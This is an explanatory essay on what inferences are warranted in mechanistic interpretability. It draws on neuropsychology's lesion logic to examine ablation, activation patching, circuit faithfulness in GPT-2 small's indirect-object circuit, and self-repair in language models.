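# Inferential Standards from Neuropsychology for Claims in Mechanistic Interpretability

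## How brains and neural networks are studied, and what can be claimed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. They remove parts of a trained network, push its internal state in a chosen direction or trace signals through it, and infer from the results what the parts do. Neurologists have drawn similar inferences about the brain since at least 1861, when Paul Broca reported on a patient who could understand speech but could say only one syllable. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and argued that this area serves speech production. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who draw conclusions about the normal mind from people with brain damage, have spent decades working out when the loss of an ability after damage to a part of the brain justifies the conclusion that the part carries out that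 ability. Cognitive neuroscientists have debated similar questions about what can be inferred from stimulation and brain scans.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, but no later ones, and brings over a weighted mix of their information. The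 second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

Attention and MLP both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the two steps of layer *k* as

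$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k),$$

where $H_{k-1}$ holds the residual stream as it enters the layer. (Real models also rescale the vectors between steps.) After the last layer, a final step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. One run yields one new token. To produce a sentence, the system appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

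An attention head in an early layer adds its output to a sum that every later layer takes as input. An experimenter can delete exactly that head's term from the sum, a precision no surgeon can match, but the deletion still changes the input to every later layer.

From here on, a component is any part of a network on which a researcher can intervene: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a feature. Features need more explanation. Early interpretability researchers took the single neuron as their unit, following the neuron doctrine in neuroscience. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), this did not work well because single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads are also polysemantic, as are many neurons in the brain, where this is called mixed selectivity.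 The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more properties than its activations have dimensions by giving each property its own direction in activation space, provided that only a few properties are active at once.

A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or output. Engineers build attention heads into a model, whereas features, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, are hypotheses about the variables that the model uses.

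The main instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In Ladner and Althoff's notation it computes

$$\mathrm{SAE}_k(H_k) = W^{\mathrm{dec}}_k\,\phi(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_k H_k + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_k) + b^{\mathrm{dec}}_k \approx H_k.$$

The encoder $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_k$ maps the activation to a much longer list of numbers, the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_k$ adds up the directions that correspond to the nonzero numbers. The two $b$ terms are learned constant offsets. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large numbers of active features. Researchers or a language model then label each feature by looking for what its most activating texts have in common. A transcoder has the same design but reproduces an MLP's output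 from its input.

The reconstruction leaves a good deal out. Sharkey and colleagues report that when a dictionary of 16 million features was used to replace activations of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to build it. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the corresponding property.

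A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. In a much-cited 2023 example, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small language model, predict the next word in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour.

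### The tools of the two fields

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) lined up the methods of neuroscience with those of interpretability, and most of the pairs below come from them.

| What the experimenter does | In brains | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a part away | Lesion from stroke or surgery; temporary inactivation by magnetic pulses or light | Ablation: replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input |
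| Pushes activity one way | Electrical stimulation | Steering: adding a chosen direction to the activations |
| Reads activity | Electrode recordings and brain scans | Probing; measuring when a feature is active |
| Moves activity from one situation to another | Mostly infeasible | Activation patching |
| Maps the connections | Wiring map of neurons, known for very few animals | The weights, known exactly |

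A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call it decoding. Both methods find correlations, so a successful probe shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not whether anything later in the network depends on that information.

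In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another and observes how the output changes. The technique has no routine counterpart in the study of brains. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. The first uses the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second uses a nearly identical target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the target prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the corresponding activation from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in that context. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the decisive information may be at another position or layer, or the network may hold a second copy of it there.

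Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It overlaps with ablation because experimenters can use a value from another input either to delete information or to insert it, depending on the question they are asking.

Patching has two limits. First, it identifies only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy can locate what makes the answer "Rome" rather than "Paris", but not the information that the answer must be a city. Second, a successful swap does not show that the component is necessary, since, as He and colleagues note, the same behaviour may arise in other ways.

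Having a full wiring map has not resolved many questions in biology. Neuroscientists have a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, and He and colleagues cite it as a case where the map alone did not explain the animal's behaviour.

### What neuropsychologists have to assume

In 1984 and 1986, the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions about minds and brains that must hold for a patient's errors to inform a theory of the undamaged mind. Max Coltheart restated these assumptions in 2001. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) review the resulting four in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*.

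The first is functional modularity, the idea that the mind consists of separable parts with different jobs. In a network, this would mean that the computation behind a behaviour divides into parts that a researcher can describe one at a time. The design of a transformer does not guarantee this. Engineers chose the division into layers and heads, but training can spread a job across many of them.

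Anatomical modularity is the further assumption that local damage can impair one part of the mind and spare the others. The equivalent assumption for a neural network is that it has components whose ablation impairs only one function. Polysemantic neurons fail this condition by definition, which is one reason researchers now ablate features as well as neurons.

The universality assumption in neuropsychology is that all people without brain damage have roughly the same functional architecture. Without it, a finding in one patient would not carry over to anyone else. The corresponding assumption in mechanistic interpretability is that networks trained from different random starting points, or by different companies, learn the same mechanism.

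The remaining assumption, which Caramazza called transparency, is that a patient's cognitive system is the normal one except for a "local" modification. Coltheart called it subtractivity and described it in terms of psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams: damage can delete boxes or arrows "but it cannot introduce new ones". Researchers need this assumption to infer the intact system from a deficit. If the remaining parts reorganised after a stroke, the patient's errors would reflect the new organisation rather than the old one. For a network, the assumption means that the ablated model computes what the intact model computes, minus one component's contribution. Ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so the model cannot slowly relearn. But later components may compensate for the loss within the same run (self-repair), and the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training.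 *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a study modelled on the language disorders that follow brain damage, therefore treats the pattern of errors after a lesion as a stress test of the model rather than as evidence of what the component normally does.

Fischer-Baum and Campana observe that only subtractivity is specific to lesion research. A brain-scan study that averages over a group of people to find a region's function depends just as much on modularity (separable parts) and universality (a shared architecture). Likewise, a researcher who labels a neural network feature from its activations and expects the label to hold in another model assumes modularity and universality, but not subtractivity, because nothing has been removed.

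Critics have disputed every item on the list. Martha Farah doubted in 1994 that either mind or brain is as modular as the method requires, and Tim Shallice objected in 2015 that universality ignores differences between people that exist before any injury. The most persistent objection is that brains are plastic and change after a stroke, so damage cannot merely subtract. Fischer-Baum and Campana answer that a change in the brain need not be a change in the cognitive system. For example, patients who lose a word-reading region in the left hemisphere often show more activity than usual in the matching region on the right. The old function may have moved there, or the right hemisphere may always have had a weak reading pathway that now has to handle all word reading. In either case, the patient has no new cognitive function.

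The extra activity may not help, either. In one study, magnetic disruption of active right-hemisphere areas improved the speech of patients with aphasia (language loss after brain damage), which suggests that those areas had been interfering. Yet patients can lose the language they had recovered after a second stroke on the right side, which suggests that the right hemisphere had been helping. This is enough to defend subtractivity against the bare observation that brains reorganise, but not to establish that it is true. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue for it mainly on the grounds that other methods have often confirmed neuropsychology's conclusions.

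Their defence also applies to only part of interpretability. Caramazza studied the functional parts of the mind and was little concerned with where in the brain they sit. Interpretability researchers usually want the location too, such as a particular head or layer. Fischer-Baum and Campana concede that reorganisation can mislead anyone who infers location from damage. Suppose region X normally performs a function and a neighbouring region takes it over after a stroke. Patients with damage to X still succeed at the task, and the researcher wrongly concludes that X was not needed. An ablation study runs the same risk whenever one head compensates for another. But interpretability researchers can check for this in a way clinicians cannot, by recording every later activation with and without the ablation and seeing whether anything changed besides the loss of the ablated head's contribution.

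### A ladder of claims

Calls for interpretability to learn from brain science came well before the current debate. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi et al. (2024) complained that many studies stop once they have found a component with a causal effect and call the result a mechanism. In one of their examples, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but intervening there later proved not to edit the facts reliably. He et al. (2024) recommended the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr had proposed for the brain: what a system computes, by which algorithm, and in which physical parts. In their view, interpretability had concentrated on the physical parts.

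In November 2026 Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, turned the comparison into a set of principles, each of which marks a gap between an observation and a claim about mechanism. Arranged by strength, the claims form a ladder:

1. Presence: the information is there, in the sense that an observer can recover it from the activations.
2. Use: the network's computation depends on that information.
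3. Role: a component performs a specified operation.
4. Organisation: several components with known roles depend on one another in a specified way, and together produce the behaviour.
5. Recurrence: the mechanism reappears under other conditions, such as new prompts, another training run or a larger model.

PatchLens includes the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. In Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, the logit lens at layer 20, above the word "Tower", ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This supports a claim of presence. When the user copies this activation into the Colosseum prompt, the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". For this pair of prompts, that supports a claim of use, which is higher on the ladder.

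Neither result establishes what role the activation plays. It might encode the city, or it might encode the landmark's identity, from which later layers derive the city. Patching the same activation into a prompt that asks when the Colosseum opened could distinguish these accounts. The answer should change if the activation encodes the landmark's identity and stay the same if it encodes only the city.

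Both brains and neural networks can contain information that they do not use. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy does not reliably track how much the property matters to the output. To show that a system uses information, researchers need to remove or change it and check that later computation changes as expected.

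Hu and colleagues use songbirds to illustrate a difficulty in inferring a component's role from evidence that it is used. If experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region, the bird has trouble for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing seems to disturb the circuits downstream as well. The effect of an intervention therefore combines the target's contribution with the reaction of everything connected to it. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance which operation they attribute to a component, and to derive from it where and when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same. A claim such as "this head matters for grammar" is not specific enough to yield these predictions.

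Their case for organisation comes from experiments on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a frontal motor area on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either side can hold the plan, and each can restore the other. Experiments on one side alone would not have revealed this. Interpretability researchers can study similar questions with path patching, which changes one component's effect on another and leaves its other connections alone.

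A claim about recurrence has to specify what recurs. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out stays fairly constant over training and across model sizes, while the heads that implement it change. Similarly, two training runs of a sparse autoencoder give different individual features, but each run's features together span much the same subspace of the activations.

The ladder ranks claims by strength and does not set the order of research. Hu and colleagues describe a process that a study may enter at any point and repeat. Recurrence in particular can be shown before the other claims, since a property may be decodable in ten models even if none of them uses it. Their paper illustrates its argument only with examples from earlier work and does not test whether studies that follow the principles reach more reliable conclusions.

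Two of their principles apply at every level. One is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron individually selective for them, so a search limited to selective neurons would have missed this information. The evidence from artificial networks is mixed. A unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task, but some single units have an obvious meaning, and manipulating them changes the output accordingly.

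The other principle is that every result depends on the method of measurement. Activation patching can give different results for the same network when the experimenter corrupts the input differently or scores the output with a different metric.

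## What removing a component shows

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory warned against inferring what a part does from what happens when it is removed. If removing a resistor makes a radio howl, it does not follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The resistor sets a voltage or current that other parts need, and those parts produce the howl when they run without it. The example is a problem for neuropsychology because the radio satisfies subtractivity, the assumption that damage only takes something away, and yet it does something it never did before. The same caution applies to attention heads and to the transistors of a microprocessor, which neuroscientists have since deleted one by one in simulation.

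Cutting the radio's power cord misleads in a different way. The radio goes silent, but the cord does none of the tuning or amplifying. It is a bottleneck that the other parts depend on. Brains have bottlenecks too. Many deficits come from severed connections between distant regions, as Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. A lesion anywhere along a tract can sever it, so patients with the same problem may have damage in quite different places. GPT-2's first MLP is somewhat like a bottleneck. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that it strongly influences the model's output whatever the task. An experimenter who deletes it and sees one ability collapse has learned little about that ability, unless other abilities survive the same deletion.

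### Deleting by replacement

An attention head always adds some vector to the residual stream, so an experimenter who wants to delete the head must choose a replacement for that vector, and most studies use one of three options.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | Question it answers | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What does the network lose if the component adds nothing? | Later components may depend on its usual average output, and the residual stream changes size |
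| Mean | Its average output over a set of reference prompts | What does the network lose if the output stops varying with the prompt? | The result depends on which prompts go into the average, and how many |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt | What does the network lose if the output belongs to a different prompt? | Results vary with the prompt drawn, and the new value brings in information of its own |

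Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, though it seems natural. If a head's output stays near some nonzero average, later components may rely on that average as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Removing a component also affects layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Deleting a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and magnifies the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The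 rescaling magnified the other contributions on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resample ablation. For another head, in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been raising it too.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts. Suppose a head outputs "Mary" on one prompt and "Tom" on the next. Its average output no longer identifies either person, but it may still indicate that the next word is a name. Resample ablation also keeps what the prompts have in common, but it adds more noise. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced a layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. The average of the replacements removed nearly all of the layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the results of single replacements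 varied a good deal.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the choice of ablation can change which connections count as necessary. It uses a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so there is no doubt about how the model works. At each position, the model reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, gives the head information about positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks useless, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and gave lower scores to three automatic search methods that failed to find it, all based on resampling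 or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the correct answer, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Researchers must decide whether supplying positions is part of the task, and they do so implicitly when they choose a type of ablation.

The experimenter also needs a measure of loss. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", researchers usually take the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model assigns to tokens before turning them into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

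$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}.$$

The effect of ablating a component $c$ is then the average drop over a set of prompts,

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{LD}_M(x) - \mathrm{LD}_{M\setminus c}(x)\right],$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $M\setminus c$ the model with $c$ ablated.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels out components that favour all names equally. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount matters for producing a name but not for choosing the right one. Probability can also miss heads that work against the right name. In one of their patching experiments, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 on the altered prompts, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03, and only a drop of 0.027 or more counted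 as important. One of the two heads known to work against the right name lowered the probability by 0.022 and was therefore missed. The logit difference has no such floor and detected both heads.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The field's most studied example comes from Wang et al. (2023), who studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases.

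A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues report that the model does roughly this with 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "John", duplicate token heads give most of their attention weight to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and add a vector that lowers the attention weight later heads give to John. Three name mover heads then give an average attention weight of 0.59 to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way of detecting the repetition. Two negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found the remaining group, the backup name movers, only after an ablation.

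The team used path patching to find the heads, working backwards from the output. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads whose direct path to the output mattered, then for heads that mattered to those, and so on.

To test the finished circuit, they replaced every attention head outside it with its mean over the three-name sentences and measured what was left. As a percentage, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

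$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = 100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{LD}_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{LD}_M(x)]}.$$

The circuit scored 3.10 against the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. The circuit made the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for the full model.

The same paper gives two reasons for caution about treating this as a near-complete explanation. First, the team left all the MLPs running. The model can still perform the task after losing any one MLP other than the first, but it fails if it loses all of them together, so the 26 heads do not perform the task alone. Second, faithfulness was easy to achieve. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit the team proposed.

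They therefore added a stricter test, completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing alike:

$$\left|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C,$$

where $F$ is the mean logit difference. Random choices of $K$ gave small gaps, and so did removing one whole group of heads. But a search that built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had an explanation for them.

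Some of the best evidence for the circuit comes from changing the model's input rather than from ablation. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

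### How far the 87% depends on the method

Miller and colleagues compared seven studies of circuits and related localisation work and found no two that ablated in exactly the same way. They then varied the ablation method for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when the test also followed the word positions named in the original hypothesis, which made it the version that matched the hypothesis best. This is a poor result, because a score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does.

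Scores fell when the team used resampled values instead of means, although the difference was not statistically significant for ablated connections. Scores also fell when the team ignored word positions. They rose when the team averaged over more sentences, and they were higher for sentences of the form "John and Mary … John" than for "Mary and John … John".

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average (2) by the model's (2.25) gives a faithfulness of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On their sentences, Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first also gives substantially higher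 figures, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's logit difference is close to the model's on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

Zhang and Nanda asked whether another researcher, patching one head at a time, would have found the same heads, but they did not retest the 87%. When they measured the logit difference, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" found one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. Adding random noise to that word found one of each. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every method found all three name movers. Reassuringly, every head they detected in the main experiments was already in the published circuit, but a researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have drawn a different diagram.

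The 87% describes the circuit together with a way of testing it, so it is hard to compare with a score from another paper, though this does not make the circuit an illusion. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) uses the same task to study the cases that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. That is lower than the 99.3% above, probably because the correct name has to score higher than every other token, not just one other name.

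### The part and the reaction of the rest

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues removed them all at once to check that they had missed no others. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, now had a direct effect on the answer and made up for the loss. From this ablation alone, the heads that normally write the answer would seem almost unimportant.

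An ablation can make a component seem more or less important than it is, because the measured loss includes the rest of the system's reaction to the removal. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finch experiments, published by Timothy Otchy and colleagues in 2015, in which suddenly silencing a song region also disrupted the circuits downstream. The immediate loss therefore made the region seem more important than it was. Birds recover after losing the region permanently, so it is not essential for song.

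Something similar happened in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. On normal prompts, the name movers give an attention weight of 0.58 to the right name. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). The researchers then restored the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, on which the name movers depend. This recovered the full logit difference when they had swapped names, but only about half of it when they had added noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the name movers themselves, as well as removing the information they needed.

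The mouse experiments on motor planning that Nuo Li and colleagues published in 2016 illustrate the opposite error. Each hemisphere can restore the other's activity, so someone who silenced only one side at a time could have concluded that neither was important for holding the plan. The researchers had to silence both sides together to show that this conclusion was wrong.

Eye movements in primates provide a similar case with permanent damage. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one triggers a movement. The review *Methods matter* reports that animals that lose one area have only temporary trouble, while those that lose both have a lasting deficit.

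### How much language models compensate

In language models, researchers can measure the reaction separately, because the final score of a token is a sum of contributions. If $h_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the last position and $w$ is the direction in which the model reads off the score of the right token, the component's direct effect is $w \cdot h_c$ (with the scale of the normalisation step held fixed). This is what the component contributes straight to the answer while everything else stays as it was. The total effect is the change in the score when the researcher ablates the component and lets all later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

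$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head removes that contribution, but the score falls by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a model with 7 billion parameters and measured how much later layers compensated, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a named athlete plays. In one case, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Compensation was strongest when they ablated the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the ablated layer's contribution to the score.

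Part of this 70% comes from reduced suppression rather than backup in the ordinary sense. Late MLPs often lower the score of the token that the model currently predicts, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped promoting that token. In a simple calculation from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a score and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, for a net gain of $0.3x$. Deleting the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, even though no spare component has taken over.

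Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, and found self-repair in several families of models. The amount of repair varied greatly. For some heads there was no clear relation between direct effect and measured loss, and on some tokens the model did better after the ablation. Layer normalisation, which is not a backup mechanism, alone compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because the percentages are unreliable when the direct effect is small. Individual neurons also contributed. For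 one head of Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

They also cast doubt on the label "backup". In ordinary text, some of the backup name movers copy names without any ablation. When the researchers gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began copying names on the indirect-object sentences too. Plausibly, both groups respond to the same signal that a name is still needed, and the earlier heads usually cancel it by supplying one. Induction heads and previous token heads, by contrast, do not appear to be subject to self-repair, though the two researchers base this only on informal observation.

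Later layers may routinely react to earlier ones, even in an undamaged model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly cancelled what the previous one added, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and some pairs reaching −0.4.

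To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, the researchers changed the later layer's input from $x + a$ to $x + (1+\alpha)a$, where $a$ is the earlier layer's contribution. The later layer's opposition to $a$ grew nearly linearly with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = -1$, which amounts to ablating the earlier layer, the later layer often added something in the direction of the missing $a$. The researchers caution that this extreme setting never occurs in normal use and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

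If each layer generally corrects the output of the layer before it, then ablating one layer also removes the next layer's correction, and the measured loss will tend to understate what the ablated layer had written. But GPT-2 shows no such pattern between neighbouring layers, so this correction cannot explain the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

### Removing several parts together

The usual remedy for hidden backups is the one the mouse experimenters used: remove the candidates together. For two components $A$ and $B$, a researcher can compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses,

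$$I(A,B) = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

If $I$ is clearly positive, each component can at least partly stand in for the other. A value near zero suggests that their contributions add up. One would expect a negative value if the components work in series, because once one is removed, removing the other does no further damage.

Clinicians can rarely compare damage to each of two areas alone with damage to both. Moore and colleagues describe the problem this causes when a deficit appears only after both areas are damaged. Every patient with damage to just one area then counts as evidence against a role for the damaged area, and the statistics may miss both areas. Lesion studies also cannot separate two areas that strokes always damage together. An interpretability researcher can ablate any combination of components, and GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of attention heads.

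Larger sets are harder to test and interpret. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample when they tested completeness. Each extra deletion also takes the network further from any state it was in during training, so a large drop in performance after a joint deletion may just mean that the experimenter has broken something else.

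A joint ablation rules out only the backups that researchers thought to include. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that when the same planning activity was disrupted in mice through the cerebellum, it came back quickly after the disruption ended. Because one hemisphere can restore the other, the researchers repeated the manipulation on both sides, and the activity still came back. They suggest that other cortical regions or the basal ganglia may have retained the information.

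A positive $I$ also does not show which component performs the task in the intact system. The researcher has to examine the normal run to find out. In the indirect-object circuit, direct effects measured before any ablation show that the name movers are the main source of the answer.

### Compensation without relearning

The comparison between brains and networks breaks down at a definite point. A brain can compensate within seconds, as when one hemisphere restores the other, and it can also reorganise over days or weeks. An ablated network, whose weights stay fixed, can do only the first. If the experimenter repeats the ablation on the same prompt with the same replacement, the later layers respond in exactly the same way the thousandth time as the first. (When a model writes a longer text, the words it produced under ablation do become part of its input, but that is a change in the prompt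 and not in the network.)

An ablated network does not relearn unless it is retrained, so its deficits are easier to interpret than a stroke patient's. But the lack of recovery also removes a useful check. In the zebra finches, recovery after permanent lesions showed that the effect of sudden silencing was misleading. An ablated network stays in the equivalent of the first moments after silencing. A researcher could retrain it to see whether the ability returns, but that would show what the remaining parts can learn to do, not what the ablated part did before.

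Recovery in animals also needs careful interpretation, because a behaviour can return without the original neuronal activity fully returning. After researchers chronically blocked the inhibitory neurons in a song area of zebra finches, the birds' song recovered although neuronal activity was only partly back to normal, as the title of *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* indicates.

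### What follows from one ablation

According to Moore and colleagues, the advantage of lesion studies over brain scans is that they can identify regions that are necessary for a function, not just involved in it. For a network, a claim of necessity needs several qualifications. Suppose mean ablation of a head halves the logit difference. This shows that, on these prompts and with the rest of the model unchanged, the model's usual preference for the right name depends on something in the head's output that varies across the reference prompts. This is a claim of use on the ladder of claims, and it is valuable, particularly if ablating a few heads at random does much less damage.

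A model may fail a task when a head is removed even if that head does not perform the operation in question. The head might pass on a result from an earlier layer, or it might supply a constant that later heads need to work properly. The model might also be able to do the task in another way, since a different prompt might engage a different route.

A null result supports even less, because the component may be irrelevant, other components may have compensated for its removal, or the replacement may have preserved the information that mattered, as with the positions in the compiled transformer. Researchers can check these possibilities by measuring the component's direct effect in the intact run, recording what changes downstream, and trying another replacement value, respectively. Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about what this compensation means for finding circuits, because a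 few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. The risk is greater for components near the cut-off, and when researchers use the size of the loss to measure importance.

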